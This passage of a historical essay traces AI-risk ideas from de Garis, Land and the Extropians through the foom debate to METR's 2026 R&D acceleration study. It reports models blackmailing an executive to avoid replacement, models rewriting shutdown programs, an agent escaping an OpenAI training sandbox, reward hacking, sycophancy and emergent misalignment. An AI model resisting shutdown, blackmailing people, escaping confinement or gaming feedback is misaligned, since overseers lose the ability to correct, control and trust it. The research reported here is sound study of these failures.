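Filiss accepted that engineers might one day copy a mind, but he denied that the person would move into the copy. Hans Moravec had argued that a person is a pattern rather than particular matter, because the body constantly replaces its matter. Filiss answered that the pattern constantly changes too, and we remain ourselves. He also rejected the idea that a patient could check whether the transfer was working by staying awake while tiny machines replaced the brain cell by cell. The machines would imitate the lost cells well enough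 for the remaining cells to respond as before, so the patient would notice nothing whether or not the transfer was working. This is a good argument against the test, but it also means that no such test could prove Filiss right.

Filiss's economic argument doesn't depend on what a person is. Uploads would never die, so they would keep their fortunes and professional skills, and a growing share of people would end up working for them. Then AIs without human traits to hold them back would overtake the uploads. Here Filiss relied on Moravec, who had predicted that uploads who replaced enough of their own thinking to keep up would no longer be human, and hadn't objected to the prospect. If you survive only as long as your pattern does, and competition makes you give up the pattern, uploading doesn't save you. Filiss thought uploading might be the most perfect method ever devised for wiping out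 the human race, though an unintentional one.

### De Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis wrote about the subject before the Extropians list existed, and he started in an academic journal. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in May 1989 for the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*, he asked whether people or "artilects" would be the dominant species. He worried about machines that improve themselves by trying random changes and keeping the successful ones.

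He argued that nothing else in any such machine judges the structures at the top of its design, so if the machine changes them, it has no higher standard for deciding whether the change was an improvement. Living things have only the standard of survival, and he thought artilects might end up with the same one. Their "moral circuits" could change along the way, so starting them off with something like Isaac Asimov's laws would not help much. Failed experiments would also cause trouble, since each one might be an immortal being that didn't agree to be switched off.

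Nine years later Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about the same problem, whether a machine that rewrites itself would keep its original values. Bostrom answered that an agent has a reason to protect its values from any change it can foresee. De Garis's machines lack this protection because they change at random. But a clever machine could experiment only on its skills and leave its highest goals alone, and de Garis didn't explain why it wouldn't.

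He expected armies to say that they couldn't risk stopping while the other side was building smarter "soldier robots". He thought only a world government could enforce a ban, and he wondered whether a permanent ban would itself be a crime on a cosmic scale. One option was to send the Cosmists, who favoured building artilects, to do so on a distant planet, away from the Terras (whom he later called Terrans), but the machines might come back.

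The Extropians heard about this through *Wired*. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised an interview with de Garis for the list on 28 August 1997. Finney thought de Garis's future resembled Moravec's, in which AIs in space would leave the Earth alone for a while, except that de Garis expected the Terrans to chase the Cosmists and try to destroy them. Bostrom borrowed from de Garis in the December 1997 draft of his paper, but not in the published version.

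ETC Books published *The Artilect War* in 2005. An earlier version, de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, already had separate chapters on the Cosmists, the Terrans and the war. For a conference on AI a few years after the book, de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a short paper with the same title, set out the reasoning:

1. A brain processes about 10^16 bits a second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on each atom could process 10^40, a trillion trillion times as many.
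2. Household robots will get cleverer every year until most people see where this is going and take sides.
3. The Terrans can win only if they attack before artilects exist. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives.
4. The Cosmists can work this out too, so they arm themselves first.
5. Late in the century the two sides fight with the weapons of the time, and billions die. De Garis calls this "gigadeath".

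In steps 3 and 4, each side's preparations give the other a better reason to attack, so a war could start even if both sides would have preferred peace. De Garis also had an answer to people like Max More, who hoped to avoid conflict by merging with the machines. He called them Cyborgs and argued that a heavily altered human would look much like an artilect to a Terran, so having many Cyborgs around would make the Terrans attack sooner.

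The evidence for step 5 is poor. De Garis takes a graph of deaths in major wars, which rises from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and extends it to about the 2090s. Three wars are too few to establish a law, and there has been no war of that size since 1945, although weapons have become far deadlier. He is also loose with other numbers, putting political deaths in the twentieth century at about 200 million in the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* and at about 300 million in the paper.

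De Garis also asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He concluded that the issue would divide the world bitterly. But people who go to a talk on godlike machines are an unusual sample, and their votes are weak evidence that they would go to war over the issue.

Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis* quotes another AI researcher, Chris Malcolm, who called de Garis's scenarios "entertaining science fiction horror stories". Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) said the book read like the premise of a summer blockbuster, but noted that de Garis was serious. De Garis said he was "highly ambivalent" himself. When he wrote the conference paper, he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 neural-network modules.

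### Land on the side of the machines

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, sided with the machines. In *Circuitries* (1992) he attacked Norbert Wiener for treating runaway feedback as a fault to suppress. *Machinic Desire* (1993) described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources. *Meltdown* (1994) describes a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth, and predicts that nothing human will survive the near future.

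Some of these texts are older than the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, the Warwick group that formed around Land and the theorist Sadie Plant in 1995, but they became known as part of its work. Most readers found them much later, when Urbanomic and Sequence Press collected them in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) calls Land the key figure in the revival of interest in acceleration. Benjamin Noys, a critic of the idea, had coined "accelerationism" for the view that people should push capitalism past its limits instead of resisting it.

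Land wrote about the same technologies as the Extropians but did not adopt their methods. Eric Drexler had tried to calculate what molecular machines could do. Triple Ampersand's *Beyond Nano-Monadology* (2019), a critique of Land's philosophy, quotes a passage in which Land instead makes two claims about them that nobody could check. He asserts that such machines fit neither side of the division between nature and culture, and that the division between hardware and software is collapsing too.

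Like Kaczynski, Land thought that technology develops by its own logic and that people can't direct it. Kaczynski wanted to destroy it for that reason, while Land wanted to help it along. Most work on alignment assumes that both were at least partly wrong, because there is no point in designing a machine's goals if nobody can affect the outcome. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists how much anyone can influence the direction of technology among the basic questions that divide people who write about AI.

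By the 2010s Land was a leading writer of neoreaction, a far-right movement hostile to democracy. In a 2017 essay for Verso Books, the theorist McKenzie Wark warned against reading Land's later positions into his early work. On his blog *Outside in*, Land had also begun to argue directly with Yudkowsky's circle. His post *Against Orthogonality* is his most useful contribution to the subject because it makes a claim that others can test.

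The blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes the main passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). Land starts from instrumental convergence, which his opponents accept. Yudkowsky and Bostrom regard survival, efficiency and resources as means to almost any further end. Land says that these means "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by letting a useful means grow out of proportion. Curiosity, for instance, presumably helped people's ancestors find food, and now some people spend their lives on pure mathematics. On this view, a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is a fantasy. A real one would pursue more intelligence, because intelligence improves all other means.

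But the example of curiosity also supports the other side. If a blind process can turn a way of finding food into a love of prime numbers, training might turn a machine's useful means into ends of almost any kind, however strange, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

Pollack grants that Land may be right about nature, but objects that Land can't know that there are no purposes beyond it. If there are none, Pollack argues, everyone is free to choose their own goals. Land dismissed concern for human welfare as "monkey business", but Pollack says he is "with the monkeys" and chooses the health and happiness of human societies.

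In another post, *Will-to-Think*, Land reworked a thought experiment that alignment writers use to show that an agent will protect its values. In the original, Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill, refuses a pill that would make him want to. Land instead offers him a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Bostrom's 1999 argument applied only to changes an agent can foresee, so Land's version is a fair challenge to it. Land thinks anyone who refuses the pill is turning against thought itself, but that doesn't follow. A mother might refuse it in case it made her stop loving her children, and she could think hard about the decision without making thought her highest goal.

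*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which appeared on LessWrong in April 2026, restates Land's argument in terms that alignment researchers use. It concedes that intelligence doesn't make a mind moral and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle, but argues that one would be unlikely to outcompete its rivals. As the machine's understanding of the world improved, it would have to keep working out what "paperclip" meant in terms of its latest physics, and this effort would put it behind rivals that simply pursued more intelligence.

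How far a machine falls behind by making paperclips depends on how much effort they take, and nobody knows how much that would be. If two machines each started as a single atom and kept doubling, they could double at most about 266 times, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. If paperclips slowed one machine by a thousandth, the other would be only about 20 per cent larger by the end. If they slowed it by a tenth, the other would be a hundred million times as large.

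The post admits that a machine with a stupid goal might win early and then prevent any rival from appearing, so competition could no longer weed it out. It answers that such a machine would still need great intelligence to guard its position. That is true, but the machine could use intelligence for this purpose without valuing it for its own sake. A commenter also pointed to ants, which thrive because they fit their surroundings, not because they are clever. The reply was that ants survive only because we aren't competing with them.

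None of this makes superintelligence safer for people, as the post itself says. Land disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about what would replace us and whether we should mind. He has therefore had some influence on AI risk work, but as an opponent. Its influence on him is easier to see, since his case against orthogonality depends on concepts he took from the people he was attacking.

### From the counter-offensive to e/acc

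More and his allies wanted technology to advance quickly for more ordinary reasons, such as curing disease and ageing. Their fifth conference took place in San Jose from 15 to 17 June 2001, about a year after More's reply to Joy. Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* describes the meeting as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against opponents of new technologies, including Joy, Prince Charles and the bioethicist Daniel Callahan. It calls their messages of doom anything from "innocently mistaken to ethically abhorrent". One session was about overcoming resistance from "Bioconservatives and Technophobes", and the programme billed one of its speakers as a "Luddite Tracker".

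The Singularity Institute was one of the sponsors. Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" when *Creating Friendly AI* had just come out. The 2001 conference thus included both opposition to technophobes and concern about superintelligence.

In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held a two-week online summit against *Beyond Therapy*, a report on human enhancement by President George W. Bush's bioethics council. The institute promised a short answer to the precautionary principle, which says roughly that people should not do something that might cause serious harm until they have good reason to think it safe. That year it published More's answer, the Proactionary Principle, which defends the freedom to innovate, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, and gives known dangers priority over hypothetical ones. The principle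 also requires decision-makers to count the harm a restriction does. For example, patients may die waiting for a good drug that a regulator has delayed, but newspapers seldom report these deaths, unlike those caused by a bad drug.

The principle works well when people can notice a mistake and correct it. But a machine takeover would remain hypothetical until it happened, and Bostrom had pointed out two years earlier that people can't learn from their own extinction. The principle does allow restrictions where harm is both likely and severe, so someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely could accept it in full and still ask for strict controls.

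Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter and in online newsletters in 2022. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, the charitable movement that had funded much of the work on AI safety. Its best-known founder, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He argued that physics favours structures that are good at capturing and using up energy, that life, markets and AI are successively better at it, and that people should therefore speed the process along. He had no special attachment to biological minds. His conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, since a forest fire also uses up energy very efficiently and that is not a reason to start one.

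Verdon named his computer-chip company Extropic, so he presumably knew of the Extropians. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed both Land and "Beff Jezos" among the patron saints of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which his firm published in October 2023, though this doesn't prove that he read them closely. The manifesto's argument about AI seems closer to More's views than to Land's. It says that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls this a form of murder. More had made nearly the same complaint about Joy in 2000.

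### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky held an online debate about the future of AI. The transhumanist who wrote the Mindplex account describes himself as "firmly and unapologetically" in favour of AI, so he sympathised with Yudkowsky's opponents.

Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have invented the paperclip maximiser. Reference works name two candidates, so this adds a third. Mindplex attributes no other remarks to Sandberg. Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." The Mindplex account agrees and concludes that nobody should aim for total alignment with AI. But a superintelligence might kill people because its goals differed slightly from theirs, and none of the four posed that danger to the other three.

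Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project. He argued that nobody understands how today's AI systems work, and that a superintelligence built with the same methods would kill everyone. In 1999 he had wanted his supporters to evade any regulation of AI. He now wants a worldwide treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war. Such bombing would be close to the Terran first strike that de Garis predicted, except that it would target data centres instead of Cosmists.

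The account credits several replies only to "other participants". One was that today's AI might help to build a more transparent kind. Another was the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If five safeguards each independently stop nine failures out of ten, only one failure in 100,000 gets through. This is excellent protection against accidents, but it would be much weaker against a machine that was looking for the holes, because whatever let it past one safeguard might well let it past the rest.

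More talked about the danger of not using advanced AI. He said that everyone now alive is going to die and that AI could help prevent it. His argument can be put in numbers. Ageing kills roughly 40 million people a year, about half a per cent of the world's population. If AI would cure ageing as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save more present lives than it lost only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. More evidently thinks a delay would cut the risk by less than that. Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone before it cures anyone, so in his view a year's delay would lose none of those 40 million lives.

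## Which of these ideas survive in alignment work, and which were dropped?

More and Yudkowsky still argue about delay much as More and Joy did in 2000, but several assumptions common on the mailing lists have disappeared from the discussion. For each idea, the table gives the earliest appearance found in the magazines, lists and websites, along with an earlier or independent statement and what has become of the idea.

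| Idea | Earliest outlet found | Earlier or independent statement | Present form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | *Whole Earth Review*, 1993 | Good, 1965 | AI speeding up AI research | Survives, with measurements |
| Orthogonality | Extropians list, 1998, in part | Wiener, 1960, in part | Bostrom's thesis of 2012 | Survives as a claim about what is possible |
| Instrumental convergence | Extropians list, 1999, for protecting goals | Good, 1970, on the power switch | Tests of whether models resist shutdown | Survives, with mixed evidence |
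| Confinement | *Whole Earth Review*, 1993 | Drexler, whom Vinge was answering | Sandboxes and monitoring | In use, but leaky |
| Specifying values | Extropians list, 1998 | Wiener, 1960 | Human feedback and written principles | Survives in a different form |
| One dominant AI | Yudkowsky's Sysop, 2000 | Good's "first" machine, 1965 | Fear that one company or country will pull far ahead | Disputed |
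| Uploading first | *Extropy*, 1994 | Moravec's *Mind Children*, 1988 | Research on simulating brains | Dropped as a forecast |
| Nanotechnology as the nearer danger | *Extropy*'s "nanarchy" forum | Drexler's books | A tool that a superintelligence might use | Dropped as a deadline |
| Hand-written self-improving AI | Yudkowsky's web pages, late 1990s | Good, 1965; Lenat's Eurisko | AI agents that write code and run experiments | Hand-writing dropped, self-improvement kept |

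### UberTool

On 12 November 2008, Robin Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias to imagine they were venture capitalists. In his scenario, a company called UberTool has found a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. It plans to spend millions on improving them in private, selling a few minor patents along the way, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

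This began the debate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. The two men had disagreed about the speed of an intelligence explosion since 1998, but now they also disagreed about whether it would happen in one place. If progress is fast everywhere at once, no single machine can control what happens to everyone else.

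The closest thing to UberTool that Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few groups have had such a lead in such an important technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson didn't think a few more brilliant ideas would have saved it. He wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

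Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had done too little to help his team build better tools. A mouse helps a programmer move text around, but the programmer still has to do the thinking. If moving text takes up a tenth of the working day, even a perfect mouse can save only that tenth. A program that does the thinking has no such limit, because any improvement to it also improves whatever is designing the next version. Yudkowsky called this "recursivity" and believed it helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

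Hanson also listed about 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the rest. The gap grows if early wins make later ones easier, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if competitors need one another's products, follow common standards or can find out what the others are doing. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, so their disagreement was about which factors would matter most for AI.

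So far, Hanson has been more accurate about the gap between competitors. Several companies have built AI systems of similar ability from similar designs and much of the same public text. Yudkowsky was more accurate about feedback, which outsiders have begun to measure.

### What METR measured

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to testing Good's argument on a real company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test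 scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into a single score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
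| Growth in the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the last figure might be explained by Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or by its models being less specialised for tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic blacked out most of what METR had found most informative.

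Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling implies. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, making two in all. To reach four units without any faster growth in computing power, better methods must contribute three. Methods therefore have to improve about three times as fast, or two and a half times if they contributed more to begin with. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.
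2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, doubling the output takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. The easy discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI must now be multiplying the researchers' work by about ten.

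Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. In 1998 Hanson doubted that hiring twice as many computer researchers would halve the time to the next doubling. Her figures support him on that point, since ten times as much work brings only twice the progress. But he had not allowed for AI supplying the tenfold increase.

Anthropic's staff say informally that AI multiplies their work by about 12. This only weakly supports the estimate, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

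An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing. If AI doubles the pace of progress only once, ten years of progress will take five. If the pace doubled every year, three years would bring 14 years' worth of progress at the old rate (2 + 4 + 8). Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for Good's argument, but also one of the hardest to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also notes that the speed-up surprised people who study the question closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up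 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The week METR published the two documents, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings suggest that it already had.

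METR studied only one company, so none of this shows whether one project could leave all the others behind. But Anthropic resembles UberTool in some ways. It uses models in its own research before releasing them, and it said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In Hanson's terms, the company is trying to stop the leaks that keep competitors close together.

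### Why would a chess robot resist being switched off?

Bostrom had argued in 1999 that an agent has a reason to protect its goals. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made a more general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper for an academic conference on general AI. He begins with a robot built to play chess. He writes that, unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

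This can happen without the robot having any wish to live. It predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one that leads to the most wins at chess. A robot that is switched off wins no games, so staying on scores higher. If somebody reprogrammed it to prefer draughts, it would win fewer chess games, so it has a reason to prevent that too. More computing power would help it find better moves. It also has a reason to protect its measure of success from tampering, or it might end up like the rule in Lenat's Eurisko that earned a high score by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries.

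Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless something explicitly counteracted them. He also used economics to argue that self-improving machines would develop consistent preferences. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each exchange. It can pay three times and end up with what it had at the start. A machine that notices this has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and will then behave more like the chess robot.

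In 2012 Bostrom named Omohundro's idea "instrumental convergence", the term still used today. How strongly it applies depends on the machine. A robot built to win one game and then stop has much less to gain from taking over the world than one built to win as many games as possible. A system that acts from habit, without comparing outcomes, may have none of these drives. Omohundro's argument therefore could not settle how language models would behave, and researchers have had to test them.

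*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright, Caleb Larson and colleagues, describes one of the best-known tests, run at Anthropic. The test gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In the main scenario, the model had a goal, and the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

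When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's, the models behaved properly, with one exception. This suggests that the blackmail was a means to an end, as Omohundro's argument would predict. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to succeed, and the affair was a very obvious clue. The models may also have recognised the scenario as a certain kind of story. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested.

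Palisade Research, a non-profit group, used a less dramatic set-up. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models easy mathematics problems to solve. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models rewrote the shutdown program so that they could finish. Over more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, how often they did this varied greatly by model and by the wording of the instructions. In the worst case, a model interfered with the shutdown in 97 per cent of trials, despite instructions not to.

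A model might resist shutdown because it needs to stay on to finish the problems, or because its training has taught it to get past any obstacle to finishing a task. Clearer instructions should stop the resistance if the model has misunderstood which instruction takes priority, but they should have little effect on a model with a strong drive to stay on. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explicitly told the models they tested that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's worst case shows that such an instruction does not always work, but so far the evidence fits an excessive focus on finishing tasks at least as well as a general drive to survive.

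That is only partly reassuring. Omohundro's chess robot was also just trying to finish its task.

Companies still use the old remedy of confinement every day. They run AI agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that are supposed to keep mistakes from spreading. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an agent got out of a training sandbox at OpenAI in September 2026, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In 1993 Vinge had expected competition to rush the people responsible for confining AI. OpenAI did stop in this case, but its statement refers to the same competitive pressure.

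### Values without a definition

In 2001, Yudkowsky expected programmers to design an AI's goals and write them into the program. Today nobody writes a language model's goals in code. A company first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then trains it further to give the kind of answers people want.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this further training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the robot practised whatever scored well. It learned the backflip from about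 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

If two clips have equal scores, the program predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. If one clip scores a point higher, the program predicts that people will choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible.

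Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2022, using comparisons by about 40 contractors. People preferred their trained model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Later that year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human judgements with written principles in *Constitutional AI*. The model wrote an answer, criticised it against one of 16 principles chosen at random, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers, then had a model use the principles to choose between pairs of answers, as the contractors had done.

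This is close to Bostrom's suggestion in 1999 that designers could state a superintelligence's values in ordinary language. The difficulty then was making the machine care about the statement before it was clever enough to understand it. Because language models learn from text, they could understand a sentence about honesty or harm while they were still much less capable than people in most other ways. Developers can therefore use such sentences to train them, test the results and try again.

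Billy Brown's objection that somebody must define "harm" and "human" for the machine has lost much of its force, because language models can handle such words about as well as most people do, even though nobody has produced perfect definitions. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that follows an instruction so rigidly that it keeps people alive and screaming for billions of years. That now seems less likely to happen in that form. Bostrom also argued that understanding is not enough without the will to act on it, and this has become the main problem.

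Human feedback rewards whatever pleases the person giving it, which may not be what that person wanted. Christiano's colleagues found that a simulated robot hand, meant to grasp a ball, had learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with.

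Training can also change more about a model than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user about them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful or hostile answers to those questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned both how to write insecure code and something about the character of whoever would write it without telling the user.

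A small amount of training made the model much less well-meaning without making it much less capable, so goals and capability can vary separately in a real system, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. But the model's bad traits appeared together, in a pattern familiar from human stories about villains. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would have no reason to resemble a villain. The thesis allows nearly any combination of intelligence and goals, so designers can't use it to predict which combination a particular kind of training will produce.

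### What human text made unnecessary

Few people on the lists expected capable AI to come from imitating human writing. List members knew about neural networks, which *Extropy* had explained in a seven-part series, and they often discussed computing power. But most of their plans relied on programmers who understood intelligence well enough to program it, or on scanners that could copy a brain without anyone understanding how it worked.

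In the 2008 debate, Hanson praised Cyc, Lenat's project to type millions of commonsense facts into a computer, because he thought a mind depends more on a large stock of knowledge than on a few insights into its design. Yudkowsky expected more from the insights, and he made fun of people who wanted to build AI out of neural networks without knowing how intelligence works. Hanson was right about the importance of knowledge, although typing it in by hand turned out to be a poor way to supply it. Companies have since built AI out of neural networks without that understanding, which is one reason Yudkowsky now says that nobody understands how today's systems work.

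Hand-written seed AI was the idea most clearly dropped. A small team was expected to be able to build a program that rewrites its own code, with a borrowed supercomputer at the end. Today's systems help build their successors by writing software and by suggesting and running experiments, but each new model still needs large data centres and a long period of training. This makes the process slower than the one Yudkowsky described in 1998, when he estimated that the last stage would take between an hour and a year. Governments can also see and count the data centres.

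Uploading dropped out of the forecasts because it was no longer the easiest way to copy human skills. Hanson argued for it in 1994 on the grounds that engineers can copy something they don't understand. Language models confirmed this, though companies copied people's writing instead of their brains. Some of his economics applies to AI with little change, since a trained program that can do a lawyer's work is as easy to copy as his uploaded lawyer. His advice to own shares also applies, but not his reassurance that uploads would have human friends.

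People on the mailing lists treated nanotechnology largely as a deadline for building AI. Nobody has built the molecular machines that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared, so that deadline no longer applies. A similar argument for haste has survived, with rival developers in place of nanotechnology. A company that believes someone more reckless will otherwise build superintelligence first can conclude that it should hurry, even if it thinks the technology is dangerous. Both arguments have the same weakness, because they treat the competing danger as fixed when an agreement might reduce it.

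Few people now defend the idea of the Sysop, a single AI that would run the solar system. Several companies have reached similar levels of AI capability at about the same time, so people more often imagine many AIs and worry about what happens if one of them, or its owner, gets far ahead.

### "Super intelligence" and superintelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

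Under the order, "super intelligence" means whatever US law already defines as AI, which covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A film recommendation service fits that definition, though it is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in December some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump told reporters that month that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

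The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and asks the companies for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also covers AI systems that unintentionally gain access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House adopted the lists' favourite word, "superintelligence", but not the argument that came with it. The measures could be useful, especially after the events of that September, but they make just as much sense without Good's or Vinge's ideas.

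One of the clearest signs of the influence of Good's argument is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It rests on his reasoning that machines able to do research will speed up the making of better machines, but its wording includes neither "singularity" nor "intelligence explosion", so a search for those terms would miss it.

The word and the argument appear together in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how far it may exceed human ability, which could be loosened as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To exceed a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

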